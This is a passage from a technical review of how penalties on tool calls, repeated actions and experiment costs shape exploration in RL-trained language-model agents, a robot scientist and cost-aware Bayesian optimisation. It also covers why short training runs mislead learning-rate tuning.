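| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 60.2 | 0.96 | 63.5 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search | 46.8 | 2.87 | 51.6 | 2.08 |

The penalty explains only part of the higher scores, because EAPO also changes how strongly the model learns from each token based on how sure it was of that token. On HotpotQA, one of the search question sets, removing the penalty from the 7B model's training raised its calls from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered its score from 54.1 to 51.2. Removing the token weighting lowered the score by about as much.

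EAPO training did not teach the 7B model when to do without tools on easy mathematics. Without tools or extra training, the model solved 90.2 percent of the school-level problems in GSM8K. After EAPO training, it solved 92.0 percent but still made 1.01 tool calls per problem, about as many as on far harder problems from a competition for strong high-school students. One possible reason is that the tool-free attempts came from prompts that prohibited tools, so the model may have learned to do without tools when told to, but not to make that choice itself. Chen and colleagues say that a proper test of excessive tool use would need questions ranging from easy to hard.

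EAPO is also still vulnerable to lucky guesses. If the model guesses an answer correctly one time in ten, at least one of two tool-free attempts will be right 19 percent of the time. When that happens, EAPO counts every tool call in the other attempts as extra.

Ye and colleagues avoid this by fixing the standard before training. A judge model studies a successful attempt at each task and estimates how many calls the task needs, and this number becomes the task's budget. The reward for a right answer is

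reward = 1 + 0.5·tanh(γ·(1 − u))

where u is the share of the budget the agent has used and γ sets how steep the charge is. With γ = 1, an agent that finds all the evidence with six calls earns 0.62 if the budget was three calls and 1.19 if it was ten. Repeated calls count double. Missing evidence also adds to u, so an agent that answers correctly without looking anything up counts as having spent its entire budget and earns 1. Under OTC, the same answer would earn the highest possible reward.

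The three models trained this way, each a different size, all kept calling tools. Users could choose between a sparing mode and a thorough one. Five of the six combinations of model and mode solved more GAIA tasks with fewer calls than the untrained model, and the sixth solved as many with 58.6 percent fewer calls. But on other sets of questions, the middle-sized model lost accuracy in both modes.

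*Act Wisely* (Yan, 2026) trains a model first to solve tasks and then to make fewer tool calls. Calls fell by orders of magnitude while accuracy rose.

### Tool use that falls without a charge

A fall in tool calls during training may have a cause other than a penalty on them. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) trained a model to use visual tools to answer questions about images, and its tool calls dropped from about 0.63 per question to between 0.10 and 0.12. The paper concludes that the model had learned to use tools efficiently.

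Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, studied such a decline in a model that could zoom in on parts of an image to answer questions about how objects are arranged in space. The reward depended only on the answer. The share of attempts that used the tool fell from about 20 percent to 2 percent, while accuracy rose to 59.2 percent. The researchers excluded attempts that exceeded the turn limit instead of counting them as failures, so a hidden penalty for exceeding it didn't cause the decline.

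They then changed the training in several ways:

| Training | Tool use at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 2% | 59.2% |
| Tool banned throughout | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for right answers that used the tool | 100% | 59.9% |
| Encouragement of varied output | 3% | 62.9% |
| Varied output, tool banned | 0% | 57.8% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the tool worked like scaffolding, in that using it early in training helped the model learn to do without it later. The one-point gap between the first two rows is weak evidence for this, since another training run might have closed it. The five-point gap between the last two rows is stronger evidence, because encouraging variety helped only when the model could use the tool.

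The bonus led the model to zoom in about three times as often, but mostly on the same parts of the picture. Kim and colleagues compared the areas the model selected in different attempts at the same question, and found an average overlap of 0.56 with the bonus and 0.55 without it. Encouraging variety reduced the overlap to 0.49. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of how widely an agent explores.

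Tool use can also rise when the model is rewarded only for right answers. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a model on examples of tool use, then gave all three the same reinforcement learning. Each example contained one tool call for the first copy, two or three for the second, and four or more for the third. By the end, the first copy used tools in about 75 percent of its attempts, the second in about 20 percent and the third in fewer than 10 percent. All three had about the same accuracy in training.

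To explain the divergence, Hu and colleagues analyse an idealised form of training. If I is the share of attempts at a question that use a tool, C the success rate of those attempts and D the success rate of attempts without tools, then

rate of change of I = I·(1 − I)·(C − D)

Tool use grows if attempts with tools succeed more often than attempts without them, and shrinks if they succeed less often. This fits the third copy, which learned to avoid tools because they made it less accurate. Before reinforcement learning, it answered 43.5 percent of test questions correctly when it had tools and 63.5 percent when it didn't.

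The equation also shows how a penalty affects tool use. If each attempt with a tool loses k, the last factor becomes C − k − D. Suppose attempts succeed 55 percent of the time with tools and 50 percent without. Tool use then grows with no penalty and shrinks with any penalty above 0.05. If the rates are reversed, tool use shrinks even without a penalty, and a researcher who ran only the version with the penalty could easily attribute the decline to it. Chen and colleagues and *ToolSciVer* both avoid this mistake by including a run without the penalty.

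Tool use may also collapse because the model never learned to handle the tools. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, found that models trained for right answers from the start came to prefer reasoning in text. Adding rewards for correct tool use at the same time didn't prevent this. Training worked when the first stage rewarded only handling the tools correctly, such as zooming in on the right area or turning an image upright, and the second rewarded only right answers. In the second stage, the models typically used tools more and more, though their only incentive to do so was that the tools helped.

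### Charging only for repeats

Penalizing every call gives the same penalty to a search that finds something new and one that has already failed. Dupty and colleagues avoided this by penalizing only repeated observations. Their rule widened the household agent's search and changed how it responded to its own mistakes.

In this simulation, every impossible action, such as putting down an object the agent isn't holding, returns the same message, "Nothing happens." The first such mistake in an episode isn't penalized, because the message is new. Every later mistake is penalized, even if the action is different, because the message has already appeared. After its first mistake, the agent therefore does better to check whether an action is possible before trying it.

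After 100 training steps, the agent trained with the charge averaged 4.65 mistakes after the first per episode in familiar rooms, compared with 9.87 for an agent trained without it. In unfamiliar rooms, the averages were 5.09 and 10.12. Shorter episodes explain only a small part of this difference, because the agent trained with the charge still averaged 30.3 actions in familiar rooms, compared with 33.8 for the other agent. It followed a mistake with a possible action 60 percent of the time, while the other agent did so 47 percent of the time. It completed 57.8 percent of its tasks, and the other agent completed 39.1 percent.

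Penalizing repetition widens exploration because the agent loses reward for repeating itself but not for visiting new places. A penalty on every step would cancel out between episodes that run to the step limit, since each would lose the same amount. But with a penalty of 1/40 of the success reward per repeat, an agent that repeats itself on 30 steps loses 0.75 of that reward, and one that repeats itself on 10 loses 0.25. A penalty on every action that opens or inspects something would discourage the agent from looking into a drawer for the first time as much as for the tenth.

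The rule sometimes penalizes useful experiments. If one action fails and the agent then tries a new one that also fails, it has learned something, but it sees the same message and loses reward. Dupty and colleagues assume that avoiding such failures loses no information, which is true only if the agent could have predicted them.

The rule also depends on recognising repeats, which the program does by comparing observations as text. This works where the same situation always produces the same words, but on a live website, a changed advertisement or clock could make an old page look new. Even in a simulated online shop, the fully trained agent repeated itself on 41 percent of steps, compared with 43 percent for an agent trained with a different method and no such penalty.

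### Charging for reasoning as well

A penalty on each tool call favors reasoning over calling tools, and a penalty on each token partly reverses this. Suppose a model has a 45 percent chance of being right if it answers immediately, 60 percent if it reasons for 2,000 tokens first, and 70 percent if it reasons for 300 tokens and makes one call. A right answer is worth 1, and the penalties are subtracted.

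| Charge per 1,000 tokens | Charge per call | Answer immediately | Reason | Call | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 | call |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.55 | reason |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.535 | call |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 | answer immediately |

When tokens cost nothing, the model stops calling the tool once a call costs more than 0.10. When tokens cost 0.05 per 1,000, it keeps calling the tool until a call costs more than 0.185, because the call saves 1,700 tokens of reasoning. When tokens and calls both have high costs, the model neither reasons nor calls the tool, and it answers with the least evidence.

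Penalizing tool calls doesn't always make a model reason at greater length. In *ToolSciVer*, a penalty on calls alone cut the average response from 2,760 tokens to 1,362. EAPO, which also has no penalty on tokens, produced shorter responses than plain GRPO. This may be partly because each call adds reasoning of its own, since the model has to write the request and interpret the result.

Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which length penalties that ignored difficulty often reduced performance on hard problems, which need longer chains of reasoning. The model o1 overthought slightly more at its low reasoning setting, so its results give no reason to expect that a model generating fewer tokens would return to using its tools.

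A length penalty might even reduce tool use, because some of the reasoning it discourages makes calls worthwhile. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the training examples for the copy that kept using tools averaged 623 tokens of reasoning before each call, compared with 161 for the copy that gave them up. When the researchers kept only the examples with the most reasoning before each call, about a quarter of the second copy's training text, the resulting model did better on all five test sets. If a length penalty cuts this reasoning, calls will fail more often and the model may learn to avoid them, even though they are now penalized less relative to reasoning. An experiment that varied the penalties on reasoning tokens and tool calls separately could show which effect is larger.

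## Laboratory robots and training runs: when the cheapest trial misleads

A penalty on every search, test or movement pushes an agent toward trials that incur small penalties. These trials may provide so little information that the agent has to run a great many of them. A laboratory robot that always bought the cheapest chemicals, for example, learned too little from each experiment. Low-penalty trials can also give clear results that don't hold over the longer runs the agent cares about, and repeating them only makes the agent more confident in a wrong conclusion. Researchers who tune neural networks on short training runs, for instance, have often drawn wrong conclusions about long ones.

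### The robot scientist

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes a robot that worked out what certain yeast genes do. Each experiment used a strain with one gene removed. If the yeast needs that gene to make an essential amino acid, the strain can't grow on a medium without that amino acid. The robot added one or two chemicals from the chain of reactions that produces the amino acid and checked whether growth returned. If one chemical in the chain restores growth and the chemical just before it doesn't, the missing gene probably codes for the enzyme that turns the earlier chemical into the later one.

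The robot had 8 genes to identify and 9 chemicals it could add. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* lists the chemicals' relative prices, which ranged from 10 to 9,375. Adding one or two chemicals at a time gave 45 possible experiments per gene, or 360 in all. The project allowed five rounds of two days each.

King's team compared three ways of choosing the next experiment: the cheapest one left, a random one, and the one expected to lead to the lowest total cost. Finding the cheapest sequence exactly would take too much computation, so the robot used an approximation, which King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, give in full. In simplified notation it is

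expected total cost = C + M·[p·J(growth) + (1 − p)·J(no growth)]

Here C is the price of the experiment, M is the average price of the other experiments, and p is the probability of growth. J is the estimated number of further experiments the robot will need to identify the right hypothesis among those that fit the result. For n equally likely hypotheses, J is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded up.

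Suppose eight hypotheses are equally likely and the other experiments cost 100 on average.

| Hypotheses that predict growth | Price | Hypotheses left afterwards | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| all eight | 10 | 8 | 310 |
| one | 10 | 1 or 7 | 272.5 |
| four | 50 | 4 | 250 |

The most expensive of these experiments leads to the lowest total cost because it halves the number of hypotheses whatever the result. Even a cheap experiment wastes money if every hypothesis predicts the same result, because it can't help choose between them.

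The strategy based on expected cost spent a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. Craven (2009) adds in *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* that the robot needed about as many rounds as the best of nine graduate computer scientists and biologists.

One chemical may account for most of the hundredfold saving over random choice. Phosphoenolpyruvate costs 9,375 and appears in a fifth of the possible experiments. If the price of a pair of chemicals is the sum of their prices, a random experiment costs about 2,100 on average, and phosphoenolpyruvate accounts for nearly nine tenths of that. The threefold saving over the cheapest-first strategy is better evidence that the robot chose informative experiments. In five rounds on one gene, the cheapest-first strategy would spend only 186, but it would never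 use the four most expensive chemicals.

An earlier simulation came out differently. Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues (2001), in *Combining inductive logic programming, active learning and robotics*, found that always choosing the cheapest experiment spent less on chemicals than the intelligent strategy. But it took 10 days to reach 80 percent accuracy, compared with 4 days for the intelligent strategy and 6 for random choice. The price of chemicals is an action cost, while a charge for each day is a step penalty. If choosing the cheapest experiment saves S on chemicals by the time it reaches 80 percent accuracy, it still costs more overall than the intelligent strategy once each day costs more than S/6, because it takes six days longer.

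Choosing well among the available experiments can't make up for a missing one. Two of the eight genes code for different enzymes, but in the robot's task both had the same correct answer, a list of three candidates, because the chemicals that could have separated them weren't available. The readings were also unreliable, and a wrong one can rule out the correct hypothesis. King's team put the noise at about 25 percent, mostly from contamination.

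*Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* describes a more recent system that recovered deleted gene functions in a much larger metabolic model, at a tenth of the reagent cost of random selection. The data were synthetic, and the comparison did not include the cheapest-first strategy.

### Improvement per unit of cost

The robot had a list of hypotheses to eliminate. In many other problems there is only a setting to choose, such as the composition of an alloy or the learning rate of a neural network, and each test of a setting costs money or time. Bayesian optimisation is a standard method for such problems. It keeps a probabilistic model of the results that untested settings would give, and uses the model to choose what to test next. A common measure of a setting's promise is its expected improvement,

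EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − best)]

where f(x) is the unknown result for setting x and "best" is the highest result so far. When tests differ in price, the popular choice is to divide by the cost c(x) and test the setting with the highest EI(x)/c(x).

This ratio can lead to very poor choices. Suppose the best result so far is 0 and the budget is 100. Cheap settings cost 1 each, and their results are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.2. Expensive settings cost 100 each, and their results are uniformly distributed between 0 and 10. A cheap test has an expected improvement of 0.1, or 0.1 per unit of cost. An expensive test has an expected improvement of 5, but only 0.05 per unit. So the method runs a cheap test first, which leaves too little budget for an expensive one, and it spends the other 99 units on cheap tests too. Its best result is at most 0.2, while a single expensive test would have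 given 5 on average.

With a budget of 200, the shortfall is smaller. The method runs one or two cheap tests, until the expected gain from another is small, and then runs an expensive one. The remaining budget doesn't cover a second expensive test, so the method ends with about 5 instead of the 6.7 it could expect from two expensive tests.

Astudillo, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs*, proved that for any factor, there is a problem in which the best policy does better than choosing tests by expected improvement divided by cost, by more than that factor. They proved the same for expected improvement alone, which can spend a whole budget on one expensive test when many cheap ones would each have been almost as good.

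Ranking trials by value divided by cost can mislead a search for the best setting, because only the highest result counts. A hundred trials that each improve slightly on a poor starting point may be worth hardly more than one of them. The rule is sound for packing a knapsack, where the values of the items add up.

Cost cooling, an earlier remedy, divides by c(x)^ν, where ν is the share of the budget that remains. The exponent falls from 1 toward 0, so cost matters less as the budget runs out. This wouldn't help in the example with a budget of 100, because the exponent is still 1 at the first purchase. Astudillo and colleagues instead plan several tests ahead within the budget. Their method did better than the ratio in their experiments, but planning ahead takes a lot of computation.

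### The Pandora's box index

Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*, found a way to avoid most of that computation by returning to Weitzman's costly search problem. They give each setting an index g, which is his reservation price without the discount for delay:

E[max(0, f(x) − g)] = λ·c(x)

The searcher tests the setting with the highest index. The number λ converts costs into the same units as results, so it reflects how much a unit of cost matters. The ratio does not include this information. If all tests have the same price, a searcher using the ratio will choose the same settings whether that price is a hundredth of a cent or a million dollars.

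For the cheap and expensive settings above, the index works out as follows:

| λ | Index, cheap | Index, expensive | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 5.53 | expensive |
| 0.04 | 0.07 | 1.06 | expensive |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 | cheap |

At λ = 0.05, the expensive test costs 5 and returns 5 on average, so its average net gain is zero and the cheap test is the right choice. An agent that chose by the ratio would pick the cheap test in all three rows.

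The index is optimal if the result for one setting carries no information about the others. In practice, similar settings usually give similar results, so the index is an approximation. Xie and colleagues found that it matched or beat the alternatives on most problems of moderate difficulty, including pest control and landing a simulated spacecraft. It did poorly on a task where a robot pushes objects, and methods based on expected improvement did best there. The ratio works well on many practical problems despite its flaws in theory.

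Weitzman's stopping rule also applies here. With λ = 0.01, the searcher should run another expensive test if the best result so far is below the index, 5.53, and stop if it is above. When the best result is 4, another test would add an expected 1.8 at a cost of 1. When it is 7, the same test would add only 0.45.

Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, extended this rule to settings whose results are related. The search stops when, given the results so far, no untested setting has an expected improvement greater than its cost. They proved that if the search chooses tests by the index or the ratio, the rule does no worse on average than stopping after the first test. In their experiments, many other combinations of search method and stopping rule failed to meet even this standard. Rules that continue until the best result is probably close to the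 best possible one tended to spend too much, because they ignore the cost of the remaining tests.

Like other rules that consider only the next step, this one places no value on running a cheap test that can't beat the best result so far but may show where to look next. The proof also assumes that the model of the results is right. If each test is a short training run and the designer wants the best setting for a long one, the model may predict the wrong quantity.

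### Why short training runs choose small learning rates

Training adjusts a neural network's weights in many small updates to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Since a full run takes a lot of computation, designers often use short runs to look for a good learning rate. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that short runs systematically favour rates that are too small.

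The loss is like a long valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently down to the lowest point. Each update uses a small random sample of the data, so its direction is noisy and the network keeps bouncing between the sides. With a high learning rate, it bounces higher up the sides but also moves faster along the floor. Lowering the rate reduces the bouncing, so the loss drops within a few steps. It also slows progress along the floor, but this hardly shows in a short run.

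In a small example with invented numbers, the sides are 100 times as strongly curved as the floor. At the start, bouncing adds 0.5 to the loss and the remaining distance along the floor adds 1. With a learning rate of 1, the loss from bouncing stays at 0.5, while the loss from distance shrinks by 2 percent per step. With a rate of 0.1, the loss from bouncing soon falls to about 0.03, but the loss from distance shrinks by only 0.2 percent per step.

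| Learning rate | Loss after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 310 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 1.06 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 1 throughout | 1.32 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1, then 0.1 for the last 10 steps | 1.06 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The small rate does better than the large one in a 10-step trial. In a long run, it is far better to start with a large rate to travel quickly, then lower it at the end to reduce the bouncing. A 10-step trial can't show this because it is too short to include the early stage of fast travel.

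Wu and colleagues found the same effect in a problem with 1,000 directions and 250 steps. The learning rate schedule that minimised the final loss ended at 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best constant rate and 63.86 for a schedule that minimised the loss one step at a time. The best schedule kept the rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steep directions hardly fell.

Looking one step ahead gives a poor schedule only when training has both noise and unequal curvature, as it does for most neural networks. Without noise, looking one step ahead gave the best schedule, as the theory predicts. It is also optimal for plain gradient descent if every direction has the same curvature and the same noise.

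They then tuned the learning rate of a small network that recognised handwritten digits, using runs of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The shorter the run, the faster the chosen rate fell. After 20,000 steps, the schedule chosen on 100-step runs had a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule chosen on full runs. (The gap in classification errors was less dramatic.)

More thorough tuning would not have helped, because the procedure had already found what looked like the best schedule for 100 steps, and that schedule was bad for 20,000. Wu and colleagues note that a worse procedure might get stuck at settings that happen to work well, in which case improving it would make the final network worse.

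### Whether short runs predict long ones

Short runs sometimes favour higher learning rates. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) studied warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs from zero to its peak. A longer warmup keeps rates lower early on, which slows progress at first, but with high peak rates it led to a lower loss later. Which of two schedules had the lower loss could change well after both warmups had ended. In runs of 128,000 steps, the best warmups they tested lasted between 30,000 and 50,000 steps. A designer relying on a short run would have rejected these in favour of a quicker rise to the peak. So designers can't correct for short runs just by choosing a somewhat higher learning rate than the one that performs best in them.

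The number of training steps seems to affect the best learning rate more than the amount of data does. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), the best rate changed when longer training meant more steps, but not when it meant larger batches of data per step. Tuning the rate on a smaller model did less harm. A rate tuned on a 136-million-parameter model was almost perfect for a 483-million-parameter one, and a rate tuned on a 58-million-parameter model was only slightly worse.

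Results from small models can still be misleading about other choices. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 ways of selecting training text by training a model of 125 million parameters on each. With an ordinary learning rate, the ranking was very different from that of a carefully tuned model of a billion parameters. Slightly increasing the small model's learning rate reversed the order of one pair of datasets. Researchers usually train every candidate with the same settings to keep the comparison fair, but this favours whichever dataset happens to suit those settings.

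Some results from small models do carry over to larger ones. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI agent set up by the researcher Andrej Karpathy ran 700 experiments on a small language model in two days and found 20 changes that made training faster. Each run lasted at most five minutes. Together, the changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11 percent, though some of them may have had no effect on that model or even done harm.

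A short trial can also identify the better agent but misjudge the size of its lead. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared an agent that kept what it had learned from earlier research tasks with one that started afresh each time. As the time allowed per task rose from 15 to 60 minutes, the experienced agent's lead in the first solution grew, but its lead in the final result shrank, probably because the other agent had time to catch up. There were only three repetitions, but a designer who tested only 15-minute tasks would have overestimated how much experience improves the final result on longer tasks and underestimated how much it improves the first solution.

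### A payoff that arrives late

An example with two options shows the difference between a noisy trial and a misleading one. Option A gives a reward of 1 per step throughout. Option B gives no reward for the first 20 steps and 3 per step after that.

| Steps | Total from A | Total from B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | 240 |

B is ahead from step 31 on, but without noise every 10-step trial favours A. If the payments also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 5 per step, a single pair of 10-step trials can't reliably show which option is ahead, because the difference of 10 is smaller than its standard error of 22. After 100 pairs, which take 2,000 steps, the standard error is 2.2 and A leads by 4.5 standard errors. If the agent spent the same 2,000 steps on 25 pairs of 40-step trials, B would lead by about 2.2 standard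 errors. The short trials therefore give stronger evidence, but they favour A, which is the wrong option for anyone who plans to continue past step 30.

This is unrepresentative exploration, in which the trials differ systematically from the situations the agent needs to know about. If n independent trials each have variance s², the average squared error of the estimate is

error = bias² + s²/n

Running more trials shrinks only the last term. Over 100 steps, B is better by 1.4 per step, but in a 10-step trial it appears worse by 1 per step, so the bias is 2.4 per step no matter how many trials the agent runs. The robot scientist's cheap experiments had no such bias. Their results were true but uninformative, and running enough different experiments would have made up for that.

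A step penalty makes short trials more attractive, and an agent that assumes steady rewards has no reason to run long ones. The penalty doesn't create the bias, though, since it subtracts the same amount from A and B in trials of equal length.

### Longer trials and better predictions

A minimum trial length is the simplest remedy if the designer knows how long trials need to be. A minimum of 25 steps is too short, because A's total reward is then 25 and B's is only 15. The rate of reward over the last few steps is more useful than the total. Between steps 20 and 25, B gains three times as much reward as A, which suggests that B will soon be ahead.

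Running an occasional long trial takes fewer steps than making every trial long. Suppose an agent runs nine pairs of 10-step trials and one pair of 50-step trials. That takes 280 steps, compared with 200 for ten short pairs and 1,000 for ten long ones. But the agent has to compare the long trials separately. If it adds all the results together, A has earned 140 and B 90, so the agent still wrongly prefers A.

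Whether a long trial is worth taking depends on how long the agent will use the answer. Suppose an agent knows that A yields 1 per step. It thinks there is a 5 percent chance that B yields nothing for 20 steps and 3 per step after that, and a 95 percent chance that B never yields anything. Finding out takes 21 steps, so the agent loses 21 if B never yields anything. With 1,000 steps left, a good B would yield 1,940 more than A, so the expected gain from the trial is 0.05·1,940 − 0.95·21, or about 77. The trial breaks even with about 230 steps left, so it isn't worth taking with only 60.

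The agent can also choose trial lengths at random. If each trial has a 5 percent chance of stopping after every step, it lasts 20 steps on average, and A earns an average of 20. A trial of exactly 20 steps would give B nothing. Yet B earns 21.5 on average, because a few trials last long enough for it to earn a great deal. Random stopping of this kind weights later payments exactly as a discount factor of 0.95 does. If the average length falls below about 19 steps, A comes out ahead again, so the designer still has to choose a suitable range. (An agent with a curiosity reward may lengthen its own trials, as the artificial scientist did when short experiments became predictable.)

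Another remedy is to model how results change with time. Topollai and Choromanska predict the loss after T steps with a warmup of W steps using the formula

loss = L + A·τ^(−p) + K·τ^(−q)·(W + w)^(−s), where τ = T − W/2

L is the loss that no amount of training removes, and w is a small constant that keeps the formula defined when there is no warmup. A longer warmup delays progress, which increases the A term. It also usually reduces the K term, which stands for errors that a high learning rate removes only slowly. A, K, p, q and s come from fitting the formula to training runs.

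They fitted a version of this formula to the first 32,000 steps and used it to choose warmups for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. On average, the chosen warmup gave a loss 0.0016 above that of the best warmup they tested. The gap was 0.0138 for a fixed warmup of about 1,000 steps and 0.0126 for a warmup of about 10 percent of the run. They also report useful predictions from as few as three short runs.

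A simpler correction worked for a video model. *Summer-22B* (2026) reports that learning rates found in 1,000-step runs remained effective at 100,000 steps after an adjustment based on the square root of the training length, but warns that this relationship might not hold elsewhere.

Such models can extend a pattern that has already begun to appear. After 10 steps, B's record is all zeros, so a curve fitted to it will stay at zero. Topollai and Choromanska could extrapolate because their runs already showed signs of both effects and they had a theory of why the effects occur.

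Sometimes the designer can change the short trial so that it resembles the long one in the respect that matters. In their problem with 1,000 directions, Wu and colleagues followed runs at different constant learning rates with another 50 steps at a falling rate before measuring the loss. Higher learning rates then looked better, because the extra steps reduced the bouncing that had hidden their progress. To rank datasets, Wang and colleagues trained the small model with a tiny learning rate, far too low for ordinary training. The correlation between the small model's ranking and the large model's rose above 0.95. At a tiny rate, the ranking depends mainly on whether a dataset pushes the weights in a useful direction, and much less on how well it suits a particular step size.

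Short runs can also serve as a first filter. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) studies a method for training language models on people's preferences between answers. Results after about 30 percent of a run helped predict the final ranking of settings, but how well depended on the model's size. The study therefore uses early results to decide which settings to continue first, but not as a general rule for abandoning the rest. With options like A and B, even this filter would put B last every time. An agent that also continues a few random low-ranked options would eventually find B.
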